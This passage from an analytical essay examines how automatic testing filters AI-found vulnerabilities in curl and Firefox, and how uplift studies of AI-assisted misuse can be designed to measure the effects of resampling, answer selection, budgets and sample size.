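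Mozilla doesn't report how many claims the tests rejected, so we can't calculate the model's error rate before filtering. But we can use Heelan's ratio to estimate how much expert time the tests may have saved. At fifty false alarms per real flaw, 271 flaws would have come with about 13,500 false alarms. If each had taken an hour and a half of expert time to dismiss, the low end of curl's range, the total would have been about ten person-years. The newer model probably raised fewer false alarms than o3, but even a tenth as many would have taken about one person-year to dismiss.

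A quick test also lets the model learn from failure. If nothing happens, it can revise its idea and try again immediately, whereas the novices in Active Site's laboratory sometimes waited days for a result. The samples are no longer independent, but each new attempt builds on a real result instead of an unchecked answer.

### Real flaws that aren't vulnerabilities

Automatic confirmation works less well for deciding whether a flaw matters. In May 2026, somebody with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl's code for the maintainers. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* and a companion post that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, his team agreed with one, which it rated as low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned. Running the program couldn't have settled those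 three, because the disagreement was over whether the behaviour was a fault.

In November, curl received a larger batch from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source programs for vulnerabilities. The batch contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer. The table compares these with the reports curl received earlier.

| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Other bugs |
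|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 (477 reports) | 15% | 19% |
| 2025 | under 5% | – |
| 2026, before the scanner's reports | 15–16% (in April) | about 43% |
| OSS Scanner (45 reports) | 11% | 80% |

Only four of the scanner's 45 reports described no real problem, which is a far better record than people had before AI. But the share of vulnerabilities was lower than for other reports that year. Someone who picked one of the 45 blindly would have had a 91% chance of getting a real flaw and an 11% chance of getting a vulnerability. (The 11% is partly curl's doing, because the team had recently begun to reject more of the least serious claims.)

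One of the four bad reports had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. A user who trusted the scanner's overall record and applied its patches without reading them would have made curl less safe.

Many of the 36 ordinary bugs probably failed to count as vulnerabilities because nobody was likely to run into them. Stenberg describes models that combine curl's options in ways no real application would. A test can confirm that such a combination causes a fault, but deciding whether it puts anyone at risk requires knowing how people use curl.

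Experts also find these decisions hard. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* describes confirming a vulnerability one Friday afternoon and then withdrawing it as just a bug. He also says that human reporters are no better than models at distinguishing the two. He has hardly ever seen a researcher understate a problem, so a reporter's claim that a flaw is serious is weak evidence that it is.

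Mozilla partly avoids the problem with a rule. It gives a high rating to memory errors with certain recognisable symptoms if ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. It generally doesn't check whether an attacker could exploit them. On this basis it rated 180 of the 271 flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. The rule saves experts' time but treats some harmless flaws as dangerous, which a defender can accept because the flaws need fixing anyway.

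The different standards also make it hard to compare the two projects, because a flaw that Mozilla's rule would rate high might not have passed curl's case-by-case assessment. Stenberg concluded from the scan of curl that the excitement over Mythos Preview was mostly marketing, although he added that it might do better on other code. Mozilla found hundreds of flaws with the same model, but it had a purpose-built harness and was searching a different program. Curl received one scan, after other AI tools had already prompted two or three hundred fixes.

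An attacker also needs to know whether a flaw will get him what he wants. Mozilla says that one serious flaw usually isn't enough to compromise Firefox, because the browser has several layers of defence. But Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher whom Willison quotes, argues that an attack is easy to test because it either succeeds or fails. If he is right, a program could do much of this filtering too, and the difficulty maintainers have in rating flaws would offer little protection against attackers. An attack that works on a test copy may still fail against a real target with different software or settings.

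### The work left after confirmation

People still have to handle confirmed flaws. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) says his work on each report includes checking the claim, judging its importance, writing a fix, working out when the flaw first appeared and explaining it to the public. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day. Stenberg was already working more than ever before and worried about his team.

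Models help with some of these steps. Several of the scanner's reports included patches, and a few were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. Eleven of the reported bugs were still pending when Stenberg wrote about them. At Mozilla, more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public, partly so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that attackers will then learn of these flaws slightly earlier. Automatic confirmation had led to so many good reports that the shortage of experts to assess them now affected how long users were exposed.

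### People without security training

If a program can confirm flaws, a person without security training should in principle be able to find real ones. Stenberg says that anyone with time and some willingness to experiment can now find security problems. Mozilla similarly advises software developers to start with very simple requests. In its own instructions, Mozilla mainly told the model that there was a bug in a certain part of the code and asked it to find the bug and build a test case.

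Neither measured how well untrained people do. The best indirect evidence comes from curl, where nearly all reports now involve AI and the valid share has returned to its earlier level. But Stenberg doesn't sort his reporters by training, and he often describes them as security researchers. The improvement could mean that novices now send valid reports, that novices have mostly stopped sending reports since the bounty ended, or that experts send many more. The number of reports rose after the bounty ended, so the loss of novices can't be the whole explanation, but the figures fit any mixture of the three.

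The other successes all involved experts. Heelan, Rogers and Aisle's engineers are specialists, and Mozilla's security staff built its harness on existing testing systems, with constant feedback from the engineers who had to fix the flaws. Even a specialist with a modern model mostly finds minor problems in code as well tested as curl's. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reports that after an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, apparently with OpenAI's models, the curl team had 22 issues to consider and had confirmed one as a vulnerability.

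Much of this expertise goes into building the check, though, and people without the expertise can then use it. One of curl's maintainers got OSS Scanner's 45 reports just by submitting a request to join. An untrained person with such a tool would get flaws that are nearly all real, because the tool would already have rejected most of the false ones. He would still have trouble telling which flaws mattered, and he might first need an expert to build the test if nobody had set up the program for testing.

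## Designing an uplift study that permits resampling

Most estimates of h and f come from studies designed to measure something else. An uplift study could measure both rates directly if it let participants draw many samples and recorded which ones they saw, accepted and acted on. Current designs and standards don't require this, though several come close.

### What current designs record

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools such as search engines, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Comparing people with and without the model gives the uplift. The model-alone condition shows whether the people contributed anything. They measure this by dividing the score of people with the model by the higher of the scores for people alone and the model alone. On the molecular biology questions in Scale Labs' study,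 this ratio was about 0.5.

The model-alone score depends on how many samples the model gets and who picks among them, but Vaccaro and colleagues specify neither. They advise researchers to vary how much computing the model uses and how often people can return to it, and extra samples could count as either. Their design advice doesn't include counting samples or recording how people chose among them.

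An Amazon study separates making a plan from revising one. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 people with little or no relevant training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in invented scenarios. Some planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Others planned without it and then stopped, and the rest used it from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

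Making and revising a plan are different selection problems. Someone making a plan from scratch can only keep or reject what the model offers, while someone revising a plan can also make it worse by accepting a bad change. In at least one of the four domains, the model significantly raised scores on one task and significantly lowered them on the other. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra time. A group that revised its plans on the second day with only the internet would have shown how much.

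Amazon counted uplift as material only if people did better both at making plans and at revising them, by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the measure's range. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon tested the model before release and reports that it no longer exceeded the thresholds after further safety training. Yet experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of biological cases and 69% of chemical ones. Participants may have failed to use good advice, or the internet may have been about as useful to them. The main results can't distinguish between these explanations, because Gupta and colleagues classified the conversations by keyword and didn't report how many answers people drew or which ones they kept.

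*STREAM (ChemBio)* comes closest to requiring a count of samples, but only for tests of models without human participants. Developers who follow the standard have to state their sampling strategy, such as a single attempt or the best of five, but not who or what picks the best. In one of the standard's example answers, a developer draws five responses and keeps the one with the highest score, which measures coverage if the score comes from the answer key.

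In an invented results table in the same standard, a model scores 47.3% on average over five runs and 63.7% with the best of five, extra software and more computing power. A reader can't tell how much of the 16-point gain a real user could get. The standard's preliminary advice on uplift studies covers training, incentives and the choice of models, but not samples.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that earlier standards give no guidance on documenting how people modified or accepted a model's outputs. Its 33 guidelines call for counts of AI queries and revisions, and for chat logs and screen recordings. Ten queries may be ten different questions, so a query count doesn't show how many samples someone drew for each question. Researchers could recover the candidate answers from a full chat log, but often not which one the person chose, because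 someone who silently dismisses an answer leaves no trace.

### Three factors that multiply

To succeed with a model's answer, a user must draw at least one correct sample, choose it, and carry it out. A study should measure the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The product of these probabilities is the user's chance of success.

The recount of Active Site's molecular cloning task happens to fit this pattern. About 73% of the people with models requested the right materials, 52% of those used them with a suitable method in their last attempt, and 41% of that group succeeded. The overall success rate was therefore 16%, and no single obstacle accounts for most of the failures.

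Two trials with the same success rate can differ greatly in how much better selection would help. Suppose that in the first trial, a right sample is present 90% of the time, people choose it 20% of the time when it is present, and they carry it out successfully 80% of the time. In the second, the first two figures are swapped. Both trials have a 14% success rate, but a perfect filter would raise it to 72% in the first and only 16% in the second. A developer who saw only the 14% wouldn't know how much more dangerous a good model judge could make the model.

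Some users succeed by ignoring every sample and using their own answer, or by repairing a wrong sample. These successes don't fit the product, and researchers should count them separately because they would otherwise inflate the estimate of how well people choose.

A long task may leave too few participants at the last stage to measure their performance well. If only 12 people choose a right answer, the study will show very little about how well people carry one out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos pilot with ten novices, recommends splitting a procedure into segments that each participant attempts even after failing the previous one. Researchers can likewise give every participant a right answer and measure how many can carry it out.

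Multiplying separately measured factors can give the wrong overall success rate, because people who choose well may also be better at hands-on work. Suppose the samples always include a right answer. Half of the participants choose it 80% of the time and carry it out successfully 80% of the time, while the other half do each 10% of the time. The true success rate is about 33%. But the average participant succeeds at each step 45% of the time, and multiplying those averages gives only 20%. The study therefore needs some participants who attempt the whole task.

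### Five arms

The design below has five arms. The participants in the first four are novices, and everyone has internet access.

| Arm | What participants receive | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | No model | The baseline |
| One sample | One answer to each request | Ordinary uplift |
| Many samples | Up to fifty answers to each request | The gain from resampling with the user's own judgement |
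| Many samples and a judge | The same, ranked by a model judge | The gain from a filter that needs no expertise |
| Experts | The sets that the many-sample novices drew | The effect of training on choosing |

In the arms with a model, participants write their own requests, and a program repeats each one the permitted number of times. The Oxford medical trial showed that users may leave out a decisive fact, and the study would miss the resulting loss if researchers wrote the requests. Someone who rewords a question after disliking the answer has in effect drawn another sample, so the program should count rewordings against the limit to keep participants in the one-sample arm from drawing many.

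Experts should judge the sets of samples that the novices drew instead of writing their own prompts. Both groups then have the same candidates, so any difference in results must come from how they choose. Experts may still do well by solving the problem themselves before reading any samples, as the specialists who took GPQA often could. Asking a random half of the experts to answer first would show how often this happens. The other half should start with the samples, in case committing to an answer makes people less willing to accept a different one.

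The model-alone condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend needs no participants. Researchers can use the stored sets to calculate how often a random pick, a majority vote, or the model judge's top choice would be right, and how often a set contains a right answer. If novices score below the random pick, they would have done better to copy a random answer without reading it. The same is probably true of many of Scale Labs' participants.

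The guidelines for randomised trials also require every arm to have the same interface apart from the AI help. This takes care with many samples, because a screen that displays fifty answers side by side makes contradictions easy to see. The one-sample arm should use the same screen with a single answer. An extra arm that shows fifty answers one at a time would test how much the side-by-side display helps.

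### Tasks with known answers

Researchers can't ask people to carry out a dangerous task, so they need a harmless substitute, or *proxy task*, with an answer that they know and participants can't look up. The model should get it right only occasionally, perhaps one time in twenty, because resampling matters little when the first answer is usually right. The wrong answers should also come from the model, because people who write wrong answers to fool a reader, as GPQA's question writers did, may make them more or less convincing than a model would.

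Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing whether a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks before drawing conclusions about dangerous ones. Their example of a sufficient standard is an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in results. That is a low bar, since the unexplained variation could include whatever makes the dangerous task hard to judge. For this design, the proxy should at least match the dangerous task in how a user can check an answer. A coding problem that comes with a test is therefore a poor substitute for a laboratory procedure whose failure takes a week to show.

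The proxy also has to be hard enough for a model to make a difference. The Los Alamos team wanted a task that few or no people could complete without one. Their own task turned out to be too easy, although specialists had also helped participants who got stuck. They suggest adding obstacles such as a time limit or mislabelled samples. In an early version of that study, volunteers received confident instructions from the model to press a red button on equipment that had none. Anyone at the machine could reject that advice, but not from the text alone. Values of h and f from a written task may therefore understate how well people filter practical instructions.

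To measure h and f, researchers also ask each participant whether he would act on each answer in a standard set, say twenty right and twenty wrong. The set should include many attempts at the same few questions, because Landesberg's experiment showed that a judge can score well across questions and still choose badly among answers to a single question.

Half of the answers in this set are right, and participants who notice may become more willing to accept answers than if most were wrong. A second set with the model's real proportion of right answers would show whether this happens. Participants should also rate their confidence in each answer. Researchers can then calculate h and f for a stricter user by counting an answer as accepted only if the participant accepted it with high confidence.

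### Budgets, records and incentives

The study needs fixed limits on samples, time and trials. These limits affect one another. For example, someone with fifty long answers and one hour has just over a minute for each, so giving them a hundred answers would probably change nothing. Every arm should have the same total time, including time spent reading. The internet-only group should have as many trials as the other groups, because people without a model can also try more than once.

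On a proxy task, a trial means submitting an answer and learning whether it is right. Researchers could randomly give half the participants in each arm one trial and the other half five. Arithmetic predicts that when the right answer is rare among the samples, extra trials will help poor judges more than good ones. If they don't, one likely reason is that people keep submitting nearly the same wrong answer.

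The software should store every sample and record whether the participant opened it, how long they spent on it, their verdict, their confidence and what they did next. It should also record where the final answer came from. Having participants think aloud would show why they reject answers, and the trial guidelines recommend it, but it may also make them judge more carefully. A small separate group could think aloud without affecting the main results.

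Some people in the many-sample arm will read two answers and stop, a problem common to any study of access. The trial guidelines recommend comparing participants by assigned arm, whether or not they used what it offered. That comparison shows what access does for a typical participant, but a strongly motivated misuser might read all fifty answers. Researchers could use these logs to see how well the participants who read all fifty performed, though those participants may also differ from the rest in other ways.

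Training also affects the result. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that when a study aims to find the most a model could do, participants should be familiar with AI tools or learn to use them first. They also warned that training only the model group could teach it something about the subject. Giving every arm the same training removes this difference. Lessons on checking answers might change h and f directly, so researchers could give them to a random half of each arm to test whether an afternoon of teaching makes novices better at judging answers. If it does, verification ability limits uplift less than it appears to.

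Pay should reward right answers and penalize acting on wrong ones. The volunteers in the Oxford trial and most of those on Scale Labs' written tasks earned nothing extra for being right. Researchers can also use a penalty for failed trials to imitate situations in which failure has serious consequences, and vary it to see whether people become stricter. But bonuses tempt people to break the rules, for example by using an AI model at home, so the internet group needs some monitoring.

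Researchers should register their main choices before collecting data, including the exact model, the three budgets, the smallest uplift that would cause concern and one primary outcome. They should also set a rule in advance for when a sample counts as right. A long answer with one harmless slip could be counted as right or wrong, and researchers who decided after seeing the results could move h and f in whichever direction they preferred. Registration is awkward for dangerous subjects because a public plan might reveal sensitive details. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes keep a secure register and arrange independent reviews.

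### How many people the study needs

A trial with one pass-or-fail result per person has to be large. To distinguish a 10% success rate from 25%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, researchers need about 100 people in each arm, or about 500 for a five-arm trial. Stricter statistical standards or smaller differences would raise the number.

| Success rates to tell apart | Chance of detecting the difference | Chance of a false alarm | People per arm |
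|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 25% | 80% | 5% | 100 |
| 10% and 25% | 95% | 5% | 164 |
| 10% and 25% | 80% | 0.5% | 170 |
| 10% and 25% | 95% | 0.5% | 251 |
| 10% and 15% | 80% | 5% | 686 |

The 95% in the second row is Vaccaro and colleagues' minimum, and the 0.5% in the third is the limit in the trial guidelines. Vaccaro and colleagues think overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they also want lenient corrections when a study makes many comparisons. The guidelines' limit is meant to keep weak findings from setting bad precedents in a young field. For decisions about misuse, Vaccaro and colleagues' argument is stronger, because a developer may treat a missed effect as permission to release the model. Amazon's rule makes missed effects more likely. If a study had an 80% chance of detecting a real gain in making plans and the same chance for revising them, and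 the two results were independent, it would detect both only 64% of the time.

The gain from extra samples may be much too small for an ordinary trial to detect. The hypothetical novice succeeds about 7% of the time when he chooses from a hundred samples, compared with 5% when he copies the first answer. A trial would need about 1,700 people per arm to detect this difference reliably, and one with 100 per arm would nearly always fail to detect it.

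Judgements of single answers give much more information per person. Fifty novices who each judge forty answers provide 2,000 verdicts, though these carry less information than 2,000 independent ones because some people are more trusting than others. If two verdicts by the same person on answers of the same kind have a correlation of 0.1, the study would still measure h and f to within about five percentage points each. For the invented novice, the estimate of h/f would run from about 1.3 to 1.8. If one sample in twenty is right, that range implies a success rate of about 6% to 9%, however many samples he draws. Fifty people could therefore provide good evidence against a rise to 25% in a few hours.

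The prediction depends on the formula being right, and the full arms test that. If novices with fifty samples did much better than the formula predicted from their h and f, something it leaves out must have helped them, such as learning from what they read or combining parts of several answers.

Experts should judge a different set of answers, one that is long and mostly wrong. If an expert accepts only 2% of wrong answers, a set of twenty is too small to estimate his f well. The study also needs enough experts that one or two unusual people can't decide the result, as they could on some of Anthropic's small panels.

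The Los Alamos team argues, more radically, that people and settings vary too much for formal tests and that uplift studies should aim for detailed description. In their study, three of the five people with a model completed their task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. Ten people are too few to settle much, so it was sensible to observe them closely instead. It is less clear that larger studies should do the same. A description can show how a model helped someone, but a claim that it helps very little needs support from a study with a known margin of error.

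### Counting an expert's help in bits

Researchers can also measure how much judgement a task requires before they recruit any novices. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to do this, called expert best-of-N, for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks step by step. Højmark and colleagues examined the method the same year in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*.

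When an agent can't get through part of a task, the researchers draw N candidates for each step and sort them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one they expect to make progress. The agent takes that step, and the process repeats. At the end, the researchers add up the information the expert supplied, in bits. Choosing among N equally likely options supplies log₂ N bits, so a choice between two supplies one bit and a choice among a hundred supplies about 6.6.

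Phuong and colleagues use a different formula, which doesn't include N. As Højmark and colleagues explain, picking the candidate in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits. The first candidate counts as 1 bit, the second as 2.6 and the tenth as 6.8, which is about twice the 3.3 bits in a choice among ten equally likely options. The formula amounts to giving position i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities add up to 1 over an endless list, so the researchers can use the formula without fixing the list's length. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen positions over all the steps gives an estimate of the agent's chance of succeeding without the expert.

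That estimate is usually far too low. Højmark and colleagues found severe underestimates on every task and blamed the conversion from positions to probabilities. Suppose, for example, that a task has twenty steps and every candidate at each step is good. The expert always takes the first, which counts as 1 bit a step, so the formula puts the agent's chance of succeeding alone at about one in a million. In fact the agent would succeed every time. Anyone who used expert bits to argue that a model was safe could therefore be badly wrong.

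An uplift study can measure a user's judgement in bits without using the formula. If a random sample is right with probability p and the user's chosen sample is right with probability q, his judgement supplies log₂(q/p) bits. When p is 5%, a perfect judge supplies 4.3 bits. The invented expert, who ends up right 68% of the time, supplies about 3.8, and the novice supplies about half a bit. Bits from successive choices add up if p and q are the probabilities for each choice given that the earlier ones were right. A task with ten such choices would then need about 43 bits. The novice would supply about 5, so he would have almost no chance of getting all ten right.

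Expert bits don't seem to be widely used in uplift research, and none of the trials with novices at Oxford, Scale Labs or Active Site used them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reuses the DeepMind study's records, but only those from its other method, in which the researchers split a task into milestones and ran the agent ten times from a prepared start at each one. On a task with four milestones, two of Google's Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. From these forty failures per model, Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the whole task below one in 2,700. A similar bound from full attempts would have required about 10,000 failures in a row.

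This saving would be very useful in a laboratory trial, where one attempt can take weeks, but it depends on the prepared starts resembling situations that an agent or a person would reach alone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* treats this as an open assumption and describes its calculation from the records as a heuristic. Højmark and colleagues found that the milestone method also underestimates success on many real tasks. The same caution applies to a trial that gives people right answers and multiplies the results.

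### What a null result supports

A trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small. Suppose that ten of 100 people succeed with many samples from a model and ten of 100 succeed with only the internet. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.4 to 2.3, so the result is compatible with a model that doubles people's chances. If only one person succeeded in each arm, as might happen on a task that almost nobody can do unaided, the upper limit would be about 16. The trial then couldn't rule out a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest uplift that would matter.

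Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend an *equivalence test*, in which researchers state in advance the largest uplift they would tolerate and claim safety only if the whole interval falls below that limit. A null result on success, together with a precisely measured h/f close to 1, is much stronger evidence than either alone, because the ratio shows why the extra samples didn't help.

A precise null result applies only to the study's filter and budget. Novices who gained nothing from fifty samples when they judged alone might gain a lot with a model judge, a working test or more trials. The result also applies to users who draw more samples, as long as their h and f stay the same. But Dorner and colleagues' proof implies that it can't show how well those users would do if they used the extra samples to be pickier.

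The result also goes out of date quickly, because a new model can change both p and f. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift for new models from their benchmark scores and the results of earlier trials. Benchmark scores track p reasonably well, but they don't measure how convincing the wrong answers are. A better shortcut would be to generate fresh sets of answers from the new model and have another fifty people judge them. This would take days, while a laboratory trial takes a year or more.

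The trial guidelines include a template for stating a result, with blanks for the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. A study that permits resampling should add blanks for the filter and the three budgets. A result might then read: "Novices who chose among up to fifty answers using only their own judgement, with eight hours and three trials, were at most twice as likely to succeed as similar novices with the internet alone." That claim wouldn't cover the same novices if they had a model judge, a reliable test or a specialist to ask.
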